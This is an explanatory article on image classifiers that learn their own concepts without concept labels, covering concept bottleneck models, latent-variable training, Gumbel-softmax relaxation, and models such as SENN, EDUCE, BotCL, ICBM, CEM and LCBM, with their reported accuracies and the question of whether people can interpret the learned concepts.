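# Image classifiers that discover their own concepts with latent variable models, and whether people can interpret those concepts

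## What it means for an image classifier to learn its own concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as 200 bird species. Most are neural networks, which turn pixels into a class through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers in the middle layers have no agreed meaning. A concept-based classifier has one layer where each number is meant to represent a concept, a property that a person could recognise, such as a black wing. The number is called a concept activation, and it gives the strength or probability with which the concept is present in the image. The classifier then predicts the class from these activations. In some models, people choose and label the concepts in advance. In others, the model learns unnamed concepts during training, and researchers have to check afterwards whether a person can make sense of them.

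### Concepts that people supply

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers trained with human-labelled concepts. One function, g, maps an image x to a short list of concept activations, and a second function, f, maps that list to a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For a photograph of a bird, g estimates concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and f combines those estimates to score each species. The list is called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the image. Training penalises errors in both the class and the concepts. The penalty on concept errors ties each activation to a particular concept, such as "black wing".

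This design is attractive because a user can intervene by changing a concept's value by hand and watching the prediction change. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with a model that graded arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. In bird classification, the best version misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

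*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes hard models, which pass only 0 or 1 to f for each concept, from soft models, which pass probabilities. Hard models often lose some accuracy, while soft models risk leakage, where the exact values of the probabilities carry information about the class that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

Labeling concepts also takes a lot of work. The bird dataset has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million answers. Each answer came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species (if more than half the crows have black wings, all crows do) and dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Even the cleaned labels are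 wrong for some birds, since males, females and juveniles of one species can look different. In medicine the annotators have to be doctors, although Koh and colleagues point out that adding a few labels may take little extra effort when a doctor is examining the image anyway.

### Training without concept labels

A concept bottleneck model trained only on images and their classes, without concept labels, is an unsupervised concept-based model. "Unsupervised" refers only to the concepts, because people still supply the class of every training image. *S²COPE* (2026) presents a newer method that uses neither class labels nor class names. It trains a generator of concept descriptions on feedback from unlabelled images.

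*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) splits the models that need no concept labels into two families. The first takes its concepts from large pretrained models. For example, a language model can list plausible attributes of each class, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image, can then label the images in place of a human annotator. The second family looks for recurring patterns in the data, which are named later, if at all. The first approach is limited by what the pretrained models have learned about the subject, so the second is most useful where they have learned little.

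Koh and colleagues found that networks trained on classes learned human concepts only partly. They trained simple linear readouts to find the labelled bird attributes inside an ordinary network, and these got about 9% of attributes wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. On the x-rays, readouts from SENN, a self-explaining network that learns its own concepts, did no better than readouts from an ordinary network.

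### Concepts as hidden variables

A natural way to set up the problem is to treat the concepts as latent variables, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, define as variables that belong to the model but that nobody observes. A latent variable model describes how an image might come about: the hidden variables z take some values, and the image x follows from them. The probability of an image is then a sum over every possible setting of z:

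p(x) = Σ p(x | z) p(z)

If a concept is either present or absent, its variable is a Bernoulli latent variable, equal to 1 with probability π and to 0 otherwise:

p(z) = πᶻ (1 − π)¹⁻ᶻ

The prior is the distribution of z before anyone looks at the image. For K independent concepts it is a product:

p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(zₖ)

Setting every π in the prior to 0.2, for instance, amounts to an assumption that each concept appears in about a fifth of images.

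What a classifier needs is the reverse direction, from image to concepts. This is the posterior, p(z | x), and computing it exactly means computing the sum above. With 30 yes-or-no concepts the sum has more than a billion terms for every image. The usual remedy is to train a network, the encoder, to output an approximate posterior in one pass:

q(z | x) = q(z₁ | x) × q(z₂ | x) × … × q(zₖ | x)

Each factor is a Bernoulli distribution, and the encoder computes its probability from the image. Park writes the concept layer of the standard supervised model in the same form. The two kinds of model can therefore have identical concept layers, but they differ in what gives each variable its meaning during training.

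Since p(x) is out of reach, training raises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

The first term is an average over concept values drawn from the encoder, and it is high when a second network, the decoder, can reconstruct the image from those values. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the prior for a concept is 0.2 and the encoder also outputs 0.2, the divergence is zero; if the encoder outputs 0.9, it is about 1.15. A more confident output therefore raises the bound only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the divergence. Kingma and Welling show that the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) is exactly the divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior, so a single objective improves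 both the encoder and the model of the images.

None of this involves the image's class yet. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for the class in its Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), so the same hidden concepts have to account for both the image and its label.

### Getting a gradient through a yes or no

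Training a network requires gradients, which measure how much the objective would change if each weight moved slightly. Sampling a concept as 0 or 1 prevents the encoder from getting a useful gradient. Suppose the encoder gives a concept a probability of 0.7, so its log-odds are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. We can draw a sample by picking a random number U between 0 and 1, adding the noise log U − log(1 − U) to the log-odds, and returning 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If U = 0.4, the noise is −0.41, the total is 0.44 and the sample is 1. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 makes the total 0.54, but the sample is still 1, so the gradient is zero and the encoder gets no training signal. The gradient does not exist at the one point where the sample jumps between 0 and 1.

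Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, independently found the same way round this. They replace the jump with a smooth slope, whose steepness depends on a temperature λ:

X = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log-odds + noise) / λ))

At λ = 0.5, the sample above becomes 0.71 instead of 1. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 moves it to 0.75, so it now has the gradient that was missing. At λ = 0.1, the same draw gives 0.99, which is nearly binary. At any temperature, X rounds to 1 with probability 0.7, so the relaxation preserves the odds.

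Jang and colleagues note that low temperatures give samples close to 0 or 1 but noisy gradients, while high temperatures give steadier gradients but blurrier samples. In practice, they start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Older methods can estimate gradients from truly discrete samples, but the estimates tend to be very noisy. On a model of handwritten digits with 200 Bernoulli latent variables, the relaxation reached a loss of 105.0, against 109.7 for the best of the earlier estimators Jang and colleagues tried, though its gradients are slightly biased. Training also differs from use, because the later layers receive values like 0.71 during training, and Maddison and colleagues switch back to exact zeros and ones only at test time.

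### Showing people a concept that has no name

After training, an unsupervised model's concepts have numbers but no names, so someone has to find out what each one responds to. The most common method is to look at the images that activate a concept most strongly. De Santis and colleagues use seven training images per concept. In one set of everyday photographs, the images for concept 0 showed flowers and plants, those for concept 2 showed long thin objects, and those for concept 4 showed large mammals such as bison and bears.

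Looking at a concept's top-ranked images is easy, but people can read too much into them because they are extreme cases, not typical ones. In a task with pairs of digits, the top images for the concept matching "9" all contained two nines, although the concept is meant to cover any pair with a nine in it. A handful of images also usually fits more than one description. One puzzle in the LCBM user study asked people to spot the image that didn't belong, and the right answer was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so people could agree on the answer without agreeing on the concept.

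Heat maps show where in an image a concept is active. Grad-CAM, a widely used technique, uses gradients to highlight the regions that contributed most to a concept's activation, while models with a built-in attention mechanism produce their own maps. For a photograph of a hooded merganser (a duck), the maps for three LCBM concepts highlighted the orange wing, the crest and the black beak. These maps narrow down what a concept might represent, but a highlighted wing doesn't show whether the concept is about the wing's colour, shape or texture.

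A model with a decoder allows a more direct test, at least in principle, because researchers can switch one concept on or off, generate the image again, and see what changed. This only works if the decoder can generate recognisable images. De Santis and colleagues concede that LCBM's decoder has difficulty doing this, and their displays rely on real images.

### What a good set of concepts has to do

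De Santis and colleagues set three requirements, and most of the disagreements in the field are about how to meet them together.

- **Representativity:** the concepts should capture the key features of the input image.
- **Completeness:** the concepts should be enough to do the task.
- **Alignment:** the concepts should correspond to constructs that people understand.

Completeness has the most exact definition. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, compare the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the full model, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

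completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of full model − chance)

Their example shows that the completeness score applies to a whole set of concepts and can't be divided among them. The concepts are the results of several coin flips, and the class is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing every flip gives a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one flip reduces it to 0, however many others remain.

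Alignment is the hardest of the three requirements to meet. A supervised model is aligned by design because people chose its concepts. Without concept labels, a designer can still write the other two requirements into the training objective, since reconstruction needs only images and classification needs only class labels, but neither provides information about what people find meaningful. For example, eight yes-or-no variables have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own, and such a code could be complete but meaningless to a birdwatcher.

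### The datasets

A few public image datasets recur in the experiments. The table gives their sizes as De Santis and colleagues used them, and the number of concepts they allowed in LCBM.

| Dataset | Images | Task | LCBM concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity | 70,000 handwritten digits | odd or even | 10 |
| MNIST addition | 70,000 pairs of handwritten digits | the sum of the two digits | 10 |
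| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 small colour photographs | 100 classes of objects, animals and scenes | 20 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 110,000 colour photographs | 200 everyday classes | 30 |
| CUB-200 | 11,788 bird photographs | 200 species | 112 |

Every dataset except Tiny ImageNet comes with human concepts that researchers can withhold during training and later compare with the learned ones. These are the digits themselves, CIFAR-100's 20 broader groups, and the bird attributes. Tiny ImageNet has no such concepts for comparison, so people have to judge the learned ones by looking at pictures.

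### Four views

Researchers who work on these models, or on the theory behind them, hold four main views.

- Yes-or-no concepts alone can carry the classification, provided that training makes them distinct enough from one another.
- A single number per concept is too little, and each binary concept needs a vector behind it to hold detail such as size or colour; this is the view that De Santis and colleagues built into LCBM.
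- The concept set may run to thousands of entries as long as each image uses only a few, which is the idea behind the models based on sparse autoencoders that Alshami and colleagues compare.
- Unlabelled data cannot determine which concepts a model learns, whatever its architecture, so meaningful ones require further assumptions, a result that Yeh and colleagues report in their review.

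## The view that yes-or-no concepts alone can carry the classification

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a yellow-headed blackbird using only a list of the concepts in the image, such as a yellow head and black wings. Each concept adds a fixed number to the score of each species, and the species with the highest total wins. Anyone with the list and the numbers can redo the sum by hand. The strongest argument for yes-or-no concepts is that the list contains all the information the classifier receives about the image, so a person who knows the concepts knows the reasons for the classification. Any extra input, such as exact probabilities, gives the classifier information that the list leaves out.

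The argument holds only if the concept set is complete and its concepts match what people recognise. If one concept responds to yellow heads in some photographs and yellow flowers in others, a person can still redo the sum but won't learn why the classifier chose a particular species.

Researchers developed this idea between 2018 and 2023 in three models, SENN, EDUCE and BotCL. Their results are now historical, and Alshami and colleagues included none of the three models in their 2026 benchmark of five unsupervised models.

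### SENN: weights that change with the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People can interpret such a model because each weight gives the contribution of one input. For images, though, the inputs are pixels, which mean little individually, and fixed weights limit accuracy. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) replaces the pixels with learned concepts h and lets the weights θ depend on the image x:

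f(x) = θ₁(x) h₁(x) + θ₂(x) h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x) hₖ(x)

One network computes the concepts, and another computes a separate set of weights, called relevance scores, for each class. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their relevance scores.

SENN's concepts come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. A penalty on poor reconstructions keeps the concepts informative, and a sparsity penalty encourages the model to describe each image with few concepts. SENN is not a yes-or-no model, because each concept has a continuous value that gives the degree to which a feature is present. But it established the basic design of a sum over concepts that the model learns without concept labels.

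The relevance scores create a difficulty because the network that computes them has access to the whole image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, the model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network. In the extreme case, every concept could equal 1 for every image while the relevance network did all the classifying. They therefore add a stability penalty:

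‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) measures how the class score responds to small changes in the pixels, and J(x) measures how the concepts respond to the same changes. The penalty is zero when the class score changes as if the relevance scores were constant. For example, if a concept has a relevance of 2 and a tiny change to the image raises only that concept, by 0.01, the class score should rise by 0.02. The penalty discourages the extreme case, since a model with constant concepts would have to give every image the same class score to avoid it.

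On MNIST digits, SENN reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 78.56%, reported as on par for a model of its size. One of the digit concepts seemed to represent diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s. The CIFAR-10 concepts mainly picked up colours and patterns such as stripes. In one case SENN mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer".

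SENN doesn't meet the requirement in the argument for yes-or-no concepts, because its concepts alone don't determine the prediction. The stability penalty compares only neighbouring images, so a concept can count for a class in one photograph and against it in a very different one. In the image experiments, the relevance network was also at least as large as the concept encoder, and much larger on CIFAR-10.

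Two later papers extended SENN. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) combined unlabelled concepts with human-labelled ones. *C-SENN* (2022) added contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples with one another. On BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes, C-SENN's concepts overlapped little, but they correlated little with the human concept labels.

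### EDUCE: a yes or no for every excerpt

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, made the concepts binary and the classifier's weights fixed. They designed the model mainly for text, where its three steps are easy to follow:

1. For each concept, the model selects one excerpt of three to ten words from the document.
2. It computes the probability that the excerpt shows the concept, and draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability.
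3. A linear classifier predicts the document's category from the zeros and ones alone.

In one example, a news article contains a phrase about retail sales bouncing back, which activates a concept about the economy. A phrase about a government statement activates a concept about politics. The model also selects "a midsummer slump" for a third concept but marks that concept as absent. The classifier uses this pattern of present and absent concepts to assign the article to the business category. It never receives the excerpts, which the model uses only to determine whether each concept is present.

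These steps do not require a concept's excerpts to resemble one another. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore train a second classifier to predict which concept selected a given excerpt. This needs no human labels, because the correct answer is the concept's number. The predictions can be accurate only if each concept's excerpts are similar to one another and different from those of other concepts, so adding the second classifier's error to the training objective pushes the model towards consistent concepts.

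They tested this with ten concepts on encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia) and news articles in four (AGNews). After training, they measured consistency by having a new classifier guess the concept behind each excerpt.

| Model | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia concept guesses | AGNews accuracy | AGNews concept guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.75% | – | 92.08% | – |
| Binary concepts, no consistency training | 97.4% | 25.9% | 88.2% | 31.0% |
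| EDUCE | 97.0% | 82.4% | 87.5% | 78% |

Making the concepts consistent lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on DBpedia and 0.7 on AGNews. Most of the accuracy gap with the ordinary network came from the binary bottleneck and the use of short excerpts. Bouchacourt and Denoyer also tried replacing the second classifier with a penalty on the number of active concepts, but this gave less consistent concepts (44% and 56% correct guesses) and lower accuracy.

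However, concepts that a computer can tell apart may not be meaningful to people. For one DBpedia concept, the excerpts included "is a top 50 company", "is a genus of crane fly" and "is a red portuguese wine grape". They share a grammatical pattern but no topic, so a reader would learn little from knowing the concept was present.

For images, Bouchacourt and Denoyer replaced the excerpts with patches of the picture. They trained this version on 3,000 photographs of birds, cats and dogs. Using ten concepts, it correctly classified 91.6% of another 3,000. The test was easy because there were more concepts than classes. Six of the ten concepts were each associated with a single class, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether shared concepts could distinguish 200 bird species.

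### BotCL: finding each concept in a photograph

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to harder image datasets with the Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL), described in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. A pretrained backbone divides the photograph into a grid, typically 7 by 7, and describes each cell with 128 numbers. BotCL learns a prototype for each concept, a vector representing what to look for.

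The model then compares each prototype with every cell. Small networks transform the prototype and the cell's features, and the dot product of the results gives a match score. For photographs, a sigmoid function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the concept's attention in that cell. A concept for yellow heads should have high attention in the cells that contain the head and almost none elsewhere. A concept's attention values across all cells form its map.

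The next step reduces the map to one concept activation by adding up the attention over all cells:

t = tanh(sum of attention)

The tanh function keeps the activation t between 0 and 1. If one cell has an attention of 0.9 and the rest have none, t is 0.72. With two such cells it is 0.95, and with three it is 0.99. For a concept to register as absent, its attention has to be very close to zero in every cell, because even 0.02 in each of 49 cells would give an activation of 0.75.

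Finally, a single linear layer multiplies the activations by a table of weights W to get the class scores:

scores = W t

A concept's presence supports the class if its weight is positive and counts against it if the weight is negative. There is no constant term, so a concept with zero activation contributes nothing. Unlike SENN's relevance scores, these weights are the same for every image. A person can therefore calculate each concept's contribution to a prediction by multiplying its activation by its weight. In *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, the two main concepts for a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird appeared to represent the breast and the head.

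### How BotCL learns without concept labels

Wang and colleagues add several losses, or penalties, that push the concepts towards properties they consider desirable.

For each image where a concept is active, the model combines the features of the cells that received attention. The consistency loss is low when that concept's combined features are similar across images, so a concept that highlights beaks in one photograph and branches in another would receive a high penalty. The distinctiveness loss penalises two concepts whose average features are similar, such as two that both respond to beaks.

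The quantisation loss pushes every activation towards 0 or 1. An activation of 0.5 gets the maximum penalty of 1, while 0.9 gets only 0.04. The loss does not guarantee binary values, so BotCL's concepts only tend towards yes or no, and their exact values can still carry information. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues strengthened the penalty.

The last loss ensures that the activations as a whole describe the image usefully, and it has two versions. The reconstruction version follows SENN. A decoder redraws the image from the concept activations alone, with a penalty for every pixel it gets wrong.

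The contrastive version compares pairs of images. It rescales each activation from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], then takes the dot product of the two images' activations. If all activations are exactly 0 or 1 before rescaling, this equals the number of concepts on which the images agree minus the number on which they disagree. Two images that agree on 30 of 50 concepts and disagree on 20 score 10. The loss is lower when images of the same class have positive scores and images of different classes have negative scores.

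Wang and colleagues describe the contrastive loss as self-supervision, but it uses class labels to determine which images should match. It may also conflict with human concepts. Two species of gull share most of the features a birdwatcher would list, yet the loss is low only if they differ on more than half of the model's concepts. The loss therefore favors concepts that separate classes, even where people would mostly notice what the classes have in common.

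The full objective adds these terms to the ordinary classification loss, with weights of 0.1 for reconstruction or contrast, 0.1 for quantisation, 0.05 for distinctiveness and 0.01 for consistency.

### Why redrawing works for digits and fails for photographs

A list of concepts can be enough to redraw a digit because the digit's parts have predictable positions. A 7 in MNIST almost always has a sharp angle at the top right, so a decoder that receives "sharp angle: present" can draw the angle in roughly the right place.

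Photographs don't have this regularity. Two photographs might show blackbirds with the same yellow head and black wings, one perched on the left and the other flying across the right. If both photographs have the same concept activations, the decoder has to produce the same picture for both, and the picture with the lowest average pixel error would be a blurred mixture of the two. The decoder can do better only if the concepts also encode position or background, which doesn't help identify the species.

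The results fit this explanation. In the table below, "synthetic shapes" is a dataset of simple shapes in random positions, and the ImageNet column covers the first 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with example parts learned from training images. BotCL had 50 concepts for the two photograph datasets, 20 for MNIST and 15 for the shapes.

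| Model | MNIST | Synthetic shapes | CUB-200 birds | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.740 | 0.795 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.983 | 0.785 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.725 | 0.752 |
| SENN | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.642 | 0.673 |

The reconstruction version does slightly better on MNIST and worse everywhere else. The shapes provide the clearest evidence, with accuracy falling from 0.998 with the contrastive loss to 0.785 with reconstruction. They are even simpler to draw than digits, but they are hard to reconstruct because they can appear anywhere.

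The contrastive version was 0.9 points more accurate than the ordinary network on each of the two photograph datasets. That lead is too small to show that the bottleneck improves accuracy, but in 2023 it was good evidence that a short list of nearly binary concepts could match a black box. The ordinary network was a ResNet-18, a fairly small model, and BotCL was less accurate than it on ImageNet once there were more than 200 classes.

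Wang and colleagues also tried using k-means clustering to find concepts, which groups similar image regions without regard to their class. A classifier using those clusters scored only 0.063 on the bird images. Concepts miss the details that distinguish one species from another unless the model learns them together with the classification task.

### Turning a 9 into a 0

On digits, the reconstruction version draws recognisable images, so a concept can be tested by switching it off and redrawing the image. In one example, Wang and colleagues looked at the five most frequently active MNIST concepts. Images of 0 and 9 shared concepts 3, 4 and 5 and differed only in concept 2, which was active for the 9 and highlighted the lower end of its vertical stroke.

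With all of its concepts in place, the decoder redrew the 9 as a 9. When the researchers set only concept 2 to zero, the decoder drew something like a 0, which makes sense because the remaining concepts were the ones that a 0 activates. When they removed a concept that seemed to represent the absence of a loop in a 7, a loop appeared at the top and the digit looked more like a 9. The supplementary materials show the same change across different handwritten 7s.

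These examples are persuasive because readers can compare the edited picture with the highlighted stroke. But they test only the decoder, and the classifier has its own weights for the same concepts. The digit task is also small, with only eight of the 20 available concepts ever active.

Reconstruction fails for birds, so Wang and colleagues searched for the photographs whose concepts best matched those of a yellow-headed blackbird. When they removed the concept for the yellow head, more black-headed birds appeared among the top eight results. Removing a concept for feet changed nothing, presumably because most of the photographs show feet.

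### Concepts that cover several shapes

The right concepts are known for the synthetic images, but are hard to establish for photographs because people could describe the same bird in many ways. Each synthetic image contains some of 15 shapes, of which five determine the classes and ten are distractions. The 15 classes are logical combinations of the five relevant shapes. For instance, one class applies when shape 2, 3 or 5 is present, and another when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. An image can belong to several classes at once.

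Wang and colleagues matched each relevant shape with the concept that covered it most reliably, then measured that concept's purity. Purity is the rate at which the concept covers its own shape, divided by the sum of its rates for all five relevant shapes. A concept that covers its own shape 90% of the time and only one other relevant shape, 30% of the time, has a purity of 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75.

| Method (15 concepts) | Coverage of matched shape | Purity | Accuracy |
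|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.998 |
| k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.747 |

BotCL classified almost perfectly, but its concepts tended to cover several shapes. The k-means clusters were nearly pure but much less useful for classification. This is a problem for the argument that knowing the concepts means knowing the reasons for a classification. If a concept can mean "triangle or star", people learn less from its presence than they would from a pure concept's, even when the classifier is right.

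The linear classifier may be part of the cause. One class applies when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. With a pure concept for each shape, either concept alone would have to push the score over the threshold, but both together, or neither, would have to leave it below. No pair of weights can do this. Five of the 15 classes involve such a rule, and to classify them correctly, the concept layer has to represent combinations of shapes, either by mixing them in one concept or by using additional concepts. A simple final layer is easy to read, but it moves some of the classification logic into the concepts, where it is harder to see.

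Purity on artificial shapes doesn't show how people interpret the concepts in real images. Wang and colleagues also ran a user study, in which most participants could find some consistent feature in BotCL's concepts.

### Later comparisons and a new binary model

Later researchers used these models as baselines, with varying results. SENN scored 64.2% on the birds in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but 58.8% in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021). *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) compared BotCL with a new attention-based model. On the first 200 ImageNet classes, the two were almost level at 83.0% and 83.7%. On CIFAR-100's 20 broader groups, BotCL reached 56.9%, give or take 10 points across training runs, while the paper's best model reached 93.0%. De Santis and colleagues used SENN and both versions of BotCL as baselines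 for LCBM.

The newest version of the yes-or-no approach goes further than BotCL by making the concepts exactly binary when the model is in use. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, call it the Implicit Concept Bottleneck Model (ICBM). It takes an ordinary image classifier and replaces the function that produces its final features with a smooth approximation of a step from 0 to 1:

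σ(α₁ tanh(α₀x))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and α₀ and α₁ control the shape of the step. A steep sigmoid would also approximate a step, but its gradient is tiny a short distance from zero, so training stalls. With α₀ = 1.5 and α₁ = 5, the new function is as steep at zero as a sigmoid with a slope setting of 7.5, but its gradient at x = 2 is about 220 times larger. After training, a true step replaces the approximation, and the linear classifier receives only zeros and ones.

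ICBM was about as accurate as the same networks without binary features. With a ResNet backbone, it reached 74.8% on the birds, against 74.5%, and 72.2% on Tiny ImageNet, against 72.1%. With a vision transformer, a larger and more recent type of network, it reached 88.5% on the birds, against 87.1%. This is stronger evidence than BotCL's that the classifier can do without continuous values, although ICBM uses far more concepts (one of those discussed for the bird model is number 690).

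Whether people can recognise these concepts is less clear. Park and colleagues want each concept to be consistently on or off within a class. They name it by giving a language model two lists of class names, one for each state, but no images. For one concept, the model suggested land birds versus water birds, which fits the example photographs. For another, it suggested whether a bird extracts its food or snatches it, which a photograph of a perched bird doesn't show. A name may therefore summarise the species on each list well without describing what the network detects in the image.

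## The view that each binary concept needs a vector behind it

A yes-or-no concept such as "vehicle" has the same value for a red sports car and a white lorry. De Santis and colleagues argue that this is too little information for a model with few concepts. Their model, LCBM, uses its concepts both to classify an image and to reconstruct it, and they think one number per concept limits both tasks. More concepts would carry more information, but long explanations overload people. LCBM therefore keeps the list short and gives each concept a concept embedding, a vector calculated from the image that can record details such as the vehicle's colour and size.

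The argument is more convincing for reconstruction than for classification. Thirty yes-or-no concepts can form about a billion patterns, which is plenty for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet but far too few to describe a photograph. Classification is hard because people have to recognise the concepts, and a linear layer with fixed weights has to separate the classes using only those concepts. ICBM, the exactly binary model from 2026, matched ordinary networks without any vectors, but it needed hundreds of concepts.

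### Embeddings for concepts that people have labelled

The idea comes from supervised models. Human concept labels often leave out something that the task requires, and a model restricted to those concepts then loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed a way round this. Their concept embedding model (CEM) calculates two vectors for each concept: a positive one, c⁺, for when the concept is present, and a negative one, c⁻, for when it is absent. A scoring layer takes both vectors and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The concept's embedding is a mixture of the two:

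c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If p is 0.9 for "has white wings", the embedding is 90% the positive vector, c⁺, and 10% the negative one. Training on concept labels keeps p close to the right answer. A linear layer then predicts the class from the embeddings of all the concepts, joined end to end. A user who can see that the bird has white wings can set p to 1, which replaces the mixture with c⁺. To prepare the model for such corrections, training randomly replaces p with the true label a quarter of the time.

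Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEM with models that pass one number per concept, and with a hybrid that adds extra neurons not tied to any concept. The table gives the models' accuracies in per cent. The face task has only six concepts for 256 classes, while the bird task has the usual 112.

| Model | XOR | Dot | CUB-200 birds | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 97.6 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
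| Hard concepts | 51.3 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 24.2 |
| Soft concepts | 51.4 | 48.2 | 73.0 | 25.1 |
| Soft concepts plus extra neurons | 99.2 | 96.7 | 70.7 | 30.2 |
| CEM | 99.2 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 30.6 |

The two artificial tasks show where the gains come from. In XOR, the class depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the class completely, but a linear layer can't combine them this way. BotCL had the same problem with some of its synthetic shapes.

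Dot, by contrast, uses a set of random arrows in place of each image. Each of its two concepts is whether one arrow points roughly the same way as that concept's reference arrow, and the class is whether the first two arrows point the same way as each other. Knowing both concepts barely helps predict the class, so the models with one number per concept do no better than guessing. CEM reaches 97.1% because an embedding can encode its arrow's direction.

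Dot also illustrates what critics dislike about embeddings. Nearly all of CEM's advantage on it comes from information that the concept labels don't contain. A person who read the two yes-or-no answers would still have to guess the class.

The extra neurons also restore most of the accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't justify attaching a vector to each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting concepts by hand had little effect on the hybrid model but a strong effect on CEM. They also trained both models with only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then used linear readouts to predict the other 84. The readouts were right 94.3% of the time with CEM and 91.8% with the hybrid.

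The embedding vectors for "has white wings" formed two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each group, photographs of the same species lay close together, so the vectors held information about the species as well as the wings.

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) looks for more specific concepts inside CEM embeddings. For example, a model trained with the label "contains vegetables" may have separate patterns for onions and carrots, although nobody labelled either. The paper extracts these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. This supports the claim that embeddings can hold details people would recognise, at least when labels have defined the main concept.

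### How LCBM gets from an image to a class

LCBM has no concept labels, so, like BotCL, it uses a learned prototype for each concept to decide whether the concept is present. The model works in six steps:

1. A pretrained backbone turns the image x into features g(x). De Santis and colleagues used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and kept the backbone frozen, which means that training never changes it.
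2. For each concept j, a small network hⱼ turns the features into an embedding, cⱼ = hⱼ(g(x)).
3. The model takes the dot product of the embedding and the concept's prototype tⱼ, and a sigmoid converts the result into a probability: πⱼ = sigmoid(cⱼ · tⱼ).
4. It draws a value zⱼ for the concept from a relaxed Bernoulli distribution, so that gradients can pass through the sample.
5. For each class i, a network φᵢ calculates the concept's weight from its embedding, wᵢⱼ = φᵢ(cⱼ). The class score is the sum of the weights times the concept values, and the highest score wins.
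6. The decoder receives each embedding multiplied by its concept value, zⱼcⱼ, and tries to reconstruct the image.

Step 3 can give the same probability for quite different embeddings. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and a concept's prototype is (1, 2). Images with the embeddings (0.5, 0.8) and (2.1, 0) both have a dot product of 2.1 with the prototype, which gives a probability of 0.89 that the concept is present. The classifier and decoder can still use the difference between the two embeddings.

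Each LCBM embedding has 128 dimensions, but only one direction, that of the prototype, affects whether the concept counts as present. The other 127 dimensions can encode other information. For "vehicle", they could encode colour and size, as De Santis and colleagues intend, but they could also encode the background, because hⱼ receives features of the whole image.

LCBM is stricter than CEM about absent concepts. CEM's negative embedding can pass on information even when a concept is absent. In LCBM, an absent concept has a value of 0, which removes both its contribution to the class scores and its vector from the decoder's input. The relaxed samples used in training only approach 0, so the removal is exact only when the values are binary.

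To switch a concept on by hand, someone has to supply an embedding as well as the value 1. De Santis and colleagues also use the prototype as this embedding.

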